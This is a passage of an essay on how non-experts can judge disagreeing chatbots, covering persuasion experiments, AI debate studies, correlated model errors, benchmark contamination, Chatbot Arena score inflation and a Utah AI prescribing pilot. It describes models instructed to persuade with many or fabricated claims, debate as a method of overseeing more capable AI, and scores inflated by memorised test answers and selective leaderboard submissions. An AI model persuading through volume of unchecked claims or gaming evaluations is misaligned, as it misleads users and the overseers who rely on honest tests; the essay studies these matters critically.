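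The raters in these comparisons were AI models. Zhu and colleagues compared their judgments with those of 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test, and found moderate agreement. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one, but they were not really novices. A stronger model is also wrong less often, so a user may be better off with it overall even if its remaining errors are harder to catch.

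### Counting claims

Dialectical superiority is supposed to indicate that an expert has more information, and an expert who can cite many facts seems to have more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how arguments that cite many facts affect people. The experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, then compared people's opinions after the conversation with those of a control group.

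Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim went with a shift of about 0.3 points. But the settings that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

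When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. People seem to have been swayed by the amount of apparent evidence, with little regard to whether it was true. A novice comparing two chatbots therefore has a reason not to prefer the one that gives more facts.

These were political opinions, many of which have no correct answer, and the models had instructions to persuade. A chatbot answering a question about a supplement normally has no such instructions. Also, 81% of the claims across all the experiments were accurate. The risk is greatest where an operator or developer wants users to believe something in particular.

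### What a novice can still use

Some features of a chatbot's argument are informative even if the chatbot produced it easily, because the user can check them without relying on the chatbot. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis in the philosophy of science, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows only the thesis's name can see that this is wrong, and has reason to discount the rest of the answer. Magnus thinks an implausible claim should lower a reader's trust in a chatbot but a plausible one should not raise it, because the chatbot does not distinguish its guesses from its assertions. This objection would be weaker for a chatbot whose stated confidence was accurate.

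A contradiction within an answer is just as easy to use. If chatbot A says that the supplement is safe at any dose and later advises staying below a certain dose, the user can see the problem without knowing any pharmacology. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) lists inconsistencies among the cues that people use to judge unreliability. Palod and colleagues, describing the same work, report that inconsistencies and links to sources both made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. The sources have to be real and relevant, though, and the user has to open them to benefit from that.

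A source makes part of an esoteric argument exoteric, so that a non-expert can check it. The user may not know whether a trial of the supplement was sound, but can see whether the page the chatbot cites mentions this drug. People seem willing to look if it is easy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people using an AI fact-checker gave more weight to the evidence than to anything else, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Showing the evidence beside the answer, instead of just linking to it as is usual, led them to engage with it much more.

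Explanations can be very useful when the reader can check every premise. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the model's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With explanations they did better than the model itself, but they still correctly answered fewer than half of the questions it got wrong. LSAT questions normally contain all the information a reader needs, so the reader can test the explanation against the text. This gives the reader direct argumentative justification, which doesn't depend on any view about the chatbot's expertise. The supplement question is different because its most important premises concern chemistry and clinical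 evidence that the user does not have.

Concessions are harder to interpret. A human expert's admission against her own side is good evidence because she had a reason not to make it. A chatbot may have no such reason, and may give up a sound point because the user seems annoyed. A concession is more useful if it identifies the fact that changed the answer, for example that chatbot A had assumed a low dose, because the user can then check the dose on the bottle. None of these experiments tested concessions, so how much weight to give them is unknown.

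### Two AIs before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people might supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by having two of them argue for opposite answers. A person, or a weaker AI, then decides which is right. This resembles the novice/2-expert problem, except that in most experiments with the method both debaters are copies of the same model. Neither has greater expertise, so a novice can't infer expertise from a better performance. If the debater with the right answer still tends to perform better, that must be because the truth is easier to defend. Irving and his co-authors assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A novice could then infer which position is better from how well each is defended, without deciding which speaker knows more.

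*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes how the early results depended on what the debaters knew. Short debates about a text did not help judges who lacked full access to it, but in a 2023 experiment, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same kind of setting, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness. In the political conversations, where nobody argued the other side, persuasiveness was associated with lower accuracy. Later researchers found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently help, or helped only when the debaters were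 better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A judge's verdict depends on more than whether the judge knows the truth. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The models could cite reference sources, and the judges could question the models.

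Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. Most of the advantage of debate came from judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Sceptical judges also did better after a debate, but the difference from a single adviser was small enough to be chance.

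Carro and colleagues used topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). They divided 507 people among five arrangements, and each person judged only one case. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group began below 50%, some of its gain might have come from people doubting their wrong beliefs without learning what was true.

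People who felt very confident after a debate were right about 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Style has some effect even when both sides are present. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about detective stories. Changing how one side argued moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Judges who attend to evidence may be more careful people, but the result fits the findings on checkable premises.

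### One chatbot or two

A single adviser did badly in these experiments partly because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Most people would not keep using a chatbot that was wrong so often. The results of Rahman and colleagues make a rough comparison possible. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions where the single adviser was right, and in about 37% where it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, a judge's expected accuracy is therefore

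0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

When *p* is about 70%, this also comes to about 70%, which is what judges achieved after a debate. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a reliable adviser as they responded to this one, though they would probably trust a reliable one more. The calculation still suggests that hearing one chatbot is better than hearing a debate if the chatbot is usually right about questions of this kind, and worse if it is not.

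The person with the supplement has a reason to want chatbots A and B to debate, because they disagree and picking one at random gives at best an even chance of being right. The judges with a single adviser were in a similar position, and hearing the other side would have helped them. The user could show each chatbot's argument to the other and ask for a reply, then look for premises to check against the label, the prescription or a cited page.

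Ordinary chatbots may stop disagreeing during a debate. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stay with an assigned line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. If chatbot A adopts B's view after reading its argument, the user no longer has two sides to compare, and the chatbots' agreement is not independent.

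## Judging by how many other sources agree

A person who gets different answers about a supplement from chatbots A and B could ask several more sources and side with the majority. Agreement from others is the second kind of evidence on Goldman's list, and he asks whether a novice should go by "the numbers". Anyone who thinks all speakers deserve some trust by default seems committed to going by the numbers, because each additional speaker should then add some weight to the side they support. Goldman thinks this can go badly wrong when the speakers depend on one another, as chatbot A would if it changed its answer after reading B's.

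### Gurus, rumours and second opinions

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by hearing it from any number of followers. The followers may still be very accurate, because they are right exactly as often as the guru is. Similarly, a rumour becomes no more credible when more people repeat it, if the hearer knows that they all picked it up uncritically.

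He supports this with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Let H be a claim, such as that the supplement is safe to take with the drug. X means that the first source believes H, and Y means that the second source does.

1. Learning X multiplies the novice's odds on H by P(X | H) / P(X | not-H), the same kind of ratio that measures how strongly a good performance in argument supports expertise.
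2. Learning both X and Y multiplies the original odds by P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H).
3. The rules of probability split this second ratio into two factors: [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]. The first factor is the one from step 1, so the other one measures what the second source adds.
4. A blind follower believes H whenever the guru does, so both probabilities in that other factor are 1. The factor is therefore 1, and the odds stay where the guru's opinion left them.

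Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion is extra evidence only if the second source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

Two sources are conditionally independent if, given whether H is true, knowing one source's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A second source can add evidence even if the two are only partly independent in this sense. Two reliable sources will often agree because both are right, so frequent agreement is not in itself a sign of dependence.

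Goldman describes two ways a second expert could be independent enough to count. She might reach her view without relying on the first expert, for example by running her own experiment. Or she might listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections he had not considered, and agree only after answering them. Novices may have reason to expect this of scientists, who tend to criticise one another. But when experts are fairly evenly divided, counting them seldom shows which side is right, since a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger one. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

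A novice often doesn't know how two experts are connected. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may then assume the experts are independent until they learn otherwise, and count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that this is a poor default, because a third expert or group has very often influenced both.

### Followers who know a good guru

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) accepts that judging by how many people agree is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind the guru example, which he calls the non-independence principle, is not true in general. According to this principle, a novice who knows that several people's opinions depend wholly on one another should count only one of them.

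Alves and Posselt describe Coady's counterexample in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. A weather forecaster predicts a cold day, and several sensible people believe it only because the forecaster said so. They know no meteorology, but they know how often this forecaster has been right. Their agreement gives a newcomer some reason to trust the forecast more, because people who are bad at forecasting may still be good at judging forecasters. Coady also makes a formal objection that Goldman assumes without justification that H is no more probable given both opinions than given the first alone.

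Coady's example is more convincing than the formal complaint. Goldman derives the claim that the second opinion leaves the probability unchanged, rather than simply assuming it. His premise is that the follower is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, and that premise is false in the newcomer's case. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. A newcomer who starts from even odds should have 70% confidence in the forecast. If a friend who can tell good forecasters from bad ones then accepts it, that confidence should rise to 90%. The friend did no forecasting, but would accept 64% of true predictions and only 17% of false ones, because most false predictions come from bad forecasters.

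Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses a similar case from Jennifer Lackey. During a logic exam, Chad copies Beth's answer after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. An observer who sees the matching answers gains evidence that Chad thinks well of Beth. But if the observer already knew what Chad thought of her, his copying adds nothing, and the observer would have had just as much reason to trust her answer if Chad had missed the exam. Barnett therefore suggests asking how well one could have predicted the second opinion from the first. If one could have predicted it with certainty, the second opinion adds nothing.

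Coady is right that an opinion adopted from someone else can be evidence, but it is evidence about how reliable its source is. If ten friends applied the same test to the forecaster, the newcomer should count the test once. Coady offers only a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side, and he sees some truth in Goldman's principle in the case of information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them and stop using their own information. Similarly, if chatbots A and B both rely on one web page, B's agreement may be a sign that the page is good, but only to the extent that B is selective about pages.

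### Two chatbots with the same weaknesses

Sources can also be dependent when neither has copied the other. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, while Dawn goes by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because one of the two methods has failed. Five chatbot products that run on the same language model are much like the millions who rely on one method.

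Agreement between chatbots that run on different models is harder to judge. Suppose that A and B each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that a user starts with even odds. After hearing A's answer, the user should be 80% confident in it. If B agrees and its errors are independent of A's, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which is 94%. But if B is wrong in 60% of the cases where A is wrong, then out of 100 questions both are wrong on 12 and both are right on 72. They agree on 84 questions and are right on 72 of those, so the user should be only 86% confident in an answer they share.

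Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers cases like this. If two sources have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent. A correlation of 1 means that the two sources are always wrong together. For two chatbots that are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

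| Error correlation | B wrong when A is wrong | A and B agree | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0 | 20% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

For two sources of a given accuracy, the more often they agree, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. In the top row, agreement is even stronger evidence than it would be between independent sources. Barnett thinks something close to this can happen when two people are each skilled where the other is weak.

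### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks. On a second set of questions, usually with ten options, 349 models were tested, and two models that were both wrong picked the same option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

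This 60% is how often two chatbots give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the example of A and B was how often B is wrong when A is. Both rates matter when a question has more than two possible answers, because two chatbots that give different wrong answers will disagree, which alerts the user. With four options, an answer that A and B agree on would be 98% likely to be right if their errors were independent and their wrong answers spread evenly. If B is wrong in 60% of the cases where A is, and then picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, the likelihood is 91%.

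More accurate models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for the models' developers, designs and sizes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure counts only agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, because two such models that are each right on 90% of questions will agree on at least 81% of them.

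Agreement between recent AI models is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With these figures, a second model's agreement should raise a user's confidence from 92% to about 95%, whereas independent agreement would raise it to 99%. Choosing a second model from a different company doesn't help much, since leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

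Asking many more chatbots doesn't solve the problem. If *n* sources have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven model families. Their task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

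A majority vote may do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A novice would have done better by asking only the best model, but would have needed to know which one it was.

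Low correlation between sources' errors is only useful if the sources are also accurate. Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to read their verdicts on claims, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts, it rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as the correlation between their errors.

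### Why models share mistakes

Barnett describes a class whose teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly. The students tend to get the same exam questions wrong even though nobody copies. Training text may affect language models in a similar way. Developers use much of the same public text, so a misconception common in it can end up in all of their models. Goldman had this kind of common influence in mind when he rejected Pollock's default, and the measured correlations suggest he was right, at least for chatbots.

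There is less evidence on how much each cause contributes. Kim and colleagues found that two models shared more errors if they had the same developer, the same underlying design or a similar size. Together with accuracy, these features explained 34% to 62% of the variation between pairs. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A user who consulted both could not have known that the second answer added almost nothing to the first.

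Shared training methods may also lead models to make similar errors. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and that this pattern was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on people's preferences between responses, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This step alone therefore does not seem to explain why leading models share so many errors.

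Developers also train models on the output of other models. Goel and colleagues had small models label data and then trained larger models on the labels. The larger models picked up some knowledge that only the small ones had, and presumably some mistakes too. Partly to exclude this effect, the researchers compared each of the 130 models only with other developers' models, and more accurate models still made more similar mistakes. But a developer can train on a competitor's output, so the comparison may not exclude the effect completely.

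Difficult questions could make any group of sources fail together, but difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the pattern. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it accounted for 7–14% of the gap in accuracy between the nine models and independent models on one set of questions.

### Asking the same chatbot again

The extreme case of shared error is a single chatbot answering the same question twice. Both answers depend on the same things, except for some randomness in how the model picks its words. An example from Barnett shows how little this randomness adds to the evidence. Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. He is fairly reliable and doesn't always agree with her, but anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six.

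A chatbot user is slightly better off, because the user never sees the equivalent of Beth's answer. Each reply is a noisy copy of the model's underlying tendency, and several together can show what that tendency is. Suppose a chatbot always gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and guesses afresh each time on the other 20%. It is right 80% of the time overall. If it gives the same answer twice, that answer has an 83% chance of being right, and if it gives the same answer five times, 87%. More matching answers can't raise the chance above 87.5%, because the chatbot is just as consistent on the questions it always gets wrong as on those it always gets right. If it gives two different answers, however, it must be guessing, and the user's confidence in either one should fall to 50%.

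Research on repeated sampling seems consistent with this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that took the median of 30 attempts by one model. Weak models improved a great deal and the strongest did not improve at all, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are mostly ones it makes every time. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), which tests whether models stand by their own true and false statements about films and books, points out that a model can be consistent about a subject and still be wrong.

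Even models trained separately may not be very independent. Hossain and colleagues trained one model twice, changing only the random starting point. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version to a panel was worth only about a tenth of an independent vote.

Anyone who does ask again would do better to start a new conversation, because a chatbot that can see its first answer may follow it. It also helps to ask about the opposite claim. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a person can see this without knowing any arithmetic. When two models both accepted a false claim, they also both accepted its opposite in 30–78% of cases, after a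 correction for the models' general tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true claim. That model's answers were consistent, so asking about the opposite would not reveal its error. The person with the supplement could ask in one conversation whether the combination is safe and in another whether it is dangerous. If the chatbot says yes both times, it is unreliable on this question.

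### When disagreement is worth more than agreement

If chatbots A and B have an error correlation of 0.5, agreement raises the user's confidence in A's answer from 80% to 86%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%. The difference between these two effects grows as the correlation rises. When two chatbots are very similar, their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right, because the user could have predicted it, but a disagreement, though rare, is still a strong warning.

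The absence of a warning gives little reassurance, though. B would disagree with 80% of A's wrong answers if their errors were independent, but with only 40% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

A disagreement also deserves less weight when the second source is less accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, six leading models were right 89% of the time on average, and five small ones 66% of the time. Errors had a correlation of 0.44 between two leading models but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. On these averages, a leading model's answer is 94% likely to be right if another leading model agrees with it, and 93% likely if a small model does. The small model's agreement raises the likelihood nearly as much because, although it is much less accurate, it makes different mistakes. If the small model disagrees, the likelihood falls only to 82%, compared with 50%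 if another leading model disagrees.

Sources sometimes disagree because they have answered slightly different questions. If the pharmacist is right that the supplement's safety depends on the dose, chatbot A's answer may be about a low dose and chatbot B's about a high one. Asking each chatbot which dose its answer applies to would then be more useful than asking a third chatbot to break the tie.

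### A chatbot and a person

If a pharmacist is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of chatbot A, the pharmacist's agreement with A would raise the user's confidence to 94%, while a second chatbot's agreement might raise it only to 86%. None of these studies measured how often pharmacists and chatbots make the same errors. Kohli found that human annotators were less alike than the models, with human panels worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and the nine models worth 2.2 to 2.5. But that test counted whatever most annotators said as correct, which makes it harder to compare people's errors with the models'. Pharmacists and chatbots may also have learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks.

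The pharmacist may have looked at a chatbot's answer first. Their agreement can still be evidence if they checked that answer, because checking is the second of Goldman's two routes to independence. In one version of Barnett's exam, Chad checks the answers he copies and has a 50% chance of correcting any mistake. If the pharmacist is equally likely to correct a mistake in A's answer, and never rejects a right answer, their agreement should raise the user's confidence from 80% to 89%. If the pharmacist would have repeated any answer, the user's confidence should stay at 80%.

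Approval from an untrained friend adds less. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged a model's answers using its full reasoning trace. If the friend judged A's answer as well as those people did, the friend's approval would raise the user's confidence only to about 85%. The user can learn more from either person by asking for an opinion before mentioning what the chatbot said.

Suppose two chatbots say a drug combination is safe and a pharmacist says it is not. If all three are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chatbots are 80% likely to be right. That falls to 60% if the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 50% if they run on the same model and always give the same answer. If the pharmacist is instead right 90% of the time and the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, there is only a 40% chance that the combination is safe.

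## Judging by credentials and the appraisal of others

The opinion of a pharmacist who disagrees with two chatbots deserves more weight than theirs if the pharmacist is right more often. Customers rarely have a record of a pharmacist's past answers, but they can see the pharmacist's licence. Goldman treats a licence as both an appraisal by meta-experts and a form of agreement, because certifiers pass trainees who have mastered what the certifiers consider the fundamental methods and who know or believe what the certifiers consider the basic facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the people who award it, so a diploma from a school of astrology shows only that its holder met astrologers' standards.

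### Why a licence is evidence

An examiner can ask about only a small sample of the problems that a pharmacist will meet. Suppose that 90% of competent candidates pass the examination and 10% of incompetent ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate is competent by nine, and a customer can rely on this without understanding any of the questions. The inference depends on four assumptions, and each is less secure for chatbots than for people:

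1. The certifier can tell good answers from bad ones. Experts set and mark professional examinations, but a well-known ranking of chatbots depends on the votes of ordinary users.
2. The test resembles the work. Human candidates see most of the questions for the first time, just as they will later see customers' problems for the first time. A model may have met the test questions in its training text.
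3. Skills go together. Someone who knows which drugs interact can almost always read a label and notice that a customer is confused, so the examiner need not test everything. A model can be excellent at one of these and poor at another.
4. The holder can lose the credential. A licensing board can strike off a careless pharmacist, but a chatbot's test result stays in circulation after the company has replaced the version that earned it.

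People don't meet these assumptions perfectly either. Grundmann points out that certificates and awards mostly reflect past expertise, which the holder may no longer have. He also distrusts citation counts, since controversial papers and surveys of a field attract especially many citations.

Some appraisals concern a method instead of a person. Goldman describes the governing test in American law from 1923 to 1993, which admitted scientific testimony only if its underlying method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance and peer review two of four criteria. Grundmann warns against reading too much into peer review, because reviewers often accept papers they find important and well argued without agreeing with them.

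### Examinations and benchmarks

Language models have passed medical and legal exams, which is good evidence that they have much of the knowledge these exams test. It is weaker evidence of how well they help novices. A written exam case includes the facts the examiner considers relevant, so if the patient has kidney disease, the case mentions it. A person asking a chatbot about a supplement may leave this out because they don't know it matters. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts and 60% of the time when one is missing. If users leave out a relevant fact half the time, they will get a right answer only about 78% of the time, and some of them will misunderstand it. A good pharmacist would ask about the missing fact, but a model can do well in a written exam without asking any questions.

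Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. If copies of the questions leak into the training text, a model may be able to repeat the answers from memory. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a share *L* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its score is then

*L* + (1 − *L*)*a*.

A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a test's questions, and gets 60% of the rest right, scores 72%. A user who sees only the score cannot distinguish it from a model that gets 72% right without having memorised any answers. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping their questions secret or writing new ones after a model's training ends.

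Even an honest benchmark may not help much in choosing between two chatbots that disagree. Suppose chatbot A scores 92% and chatbot B 90% on yes-or-no questions like the one about the supplement. If their errors are independent, A is right in 56% of the cases where they disagree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 62%, because the chatbots disagree less often and A's two-point lead makes up a larger share of the disagreements. The user has some reason to prefer A, but far less than a score of 92% might suggest.

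### Rankings based on users' votes

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard created in 2023, uses questions from its visitors, so new ones arrive every day. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players in sports and games. It gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and it can rank two models that have never met. On the Arena's scale, a model with score *a* should beat a model with score *b* with probability

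1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that are not ties.

Anyone can vote, so the voters are not meta-experts. On a question about drug interactions, most of them will be novices who cannot tell which answer is right. A high score shows that a model has a good reputation among users, which Goldman distinguishes from expertise. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give this some support, since longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at recognising the right ones.

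Companies have also been able to influence their scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited records of two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

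Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. With such margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. A company's versions normally differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead will be real, but the published score doesn't show how much.

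Companies can also train on data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models that anyone can download received less than a third between them. When the researchers trained a model without Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings. When 70% of the training examples came from the Arena, it won 49.9%. This training brought only limited benefits on other tasks, whereas we would expect a student whose exam results improved this much to have become better at related work too.

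A user of a highly ranked chatbot may not be using the model that earned the rank. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the company offered to the public. They also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This makes the rankings less reliable, because the scoring method depends on comparisons that are representative and link all the models to one another.

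Several of the researchers disclose that they had a stake in the results. They had submitted models from the company Cohere to the Arena, and began the audit after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than expected. The test with identical copies is still persuasive, because the selection effect follows from the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. These rules would make the scores fairer, but most voters still couldn't check the answers they vote on.

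### Developers' results and outside tests

The results table a developer publishes with a new model has the same weakness as a leaderboard that allows private testing. The developer decides which tests to include, and readers don't know how many others it ran. An outside tester's result is more informative if the tester chose the test beforehand and would have published a bad result too. The tester also needs access to the version people will use.

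Nolla Health, a New York developer, stated that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its AI system's treatment recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). To interpret this number, a patient would need to know who chose the cases, how difficult they were, and whether the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion. Utah has allowed the system to prescribe acne treatments but requires the company to pass a further test on its patients there.

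### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The Utah pilot, which Nolla Health announced in October 2026, is the closest an AI system has come to holding a licence of this kind. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with the company's app. The company says in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) that they receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the people the AI must turn away or refer to a physician, including minors, anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with severe acne or impaired organs.

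Physicians check the AI's work less closely as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The first 100 | Two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Second | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Third | No number announced | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral | None announced |

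To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The state also requires the AI to catch every case it should turn away or refer.

This is a much better test than a benchmark in one respect, because the AI does the same work with real patients that it will do later. But 100 patients is a small sample. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Acne creams are a sensible place to start partly because serious harm from them is rare.

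The 95% threshold may also be easier to meet than it sounds. The reviewing physicians see a prescription that the AI has already written, and for mild acne they might accept any of several creams. A system that gave every patient the same cream could achieve high agreement without being good at choosing treatments. An AI's record on the few patients who should not get a prescription is therefore more informative than its overall agreement rate.

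Once the pilot reaches its third stage, the sample will catch only some mistakes. If the AI writes five wrong prescriptions in a month, there is a 41% chance that a random 10% sample includes at least one of them. The physicians will also see any case where a patient reports a side effect, but a prescription that fails to work may go unnoticed.

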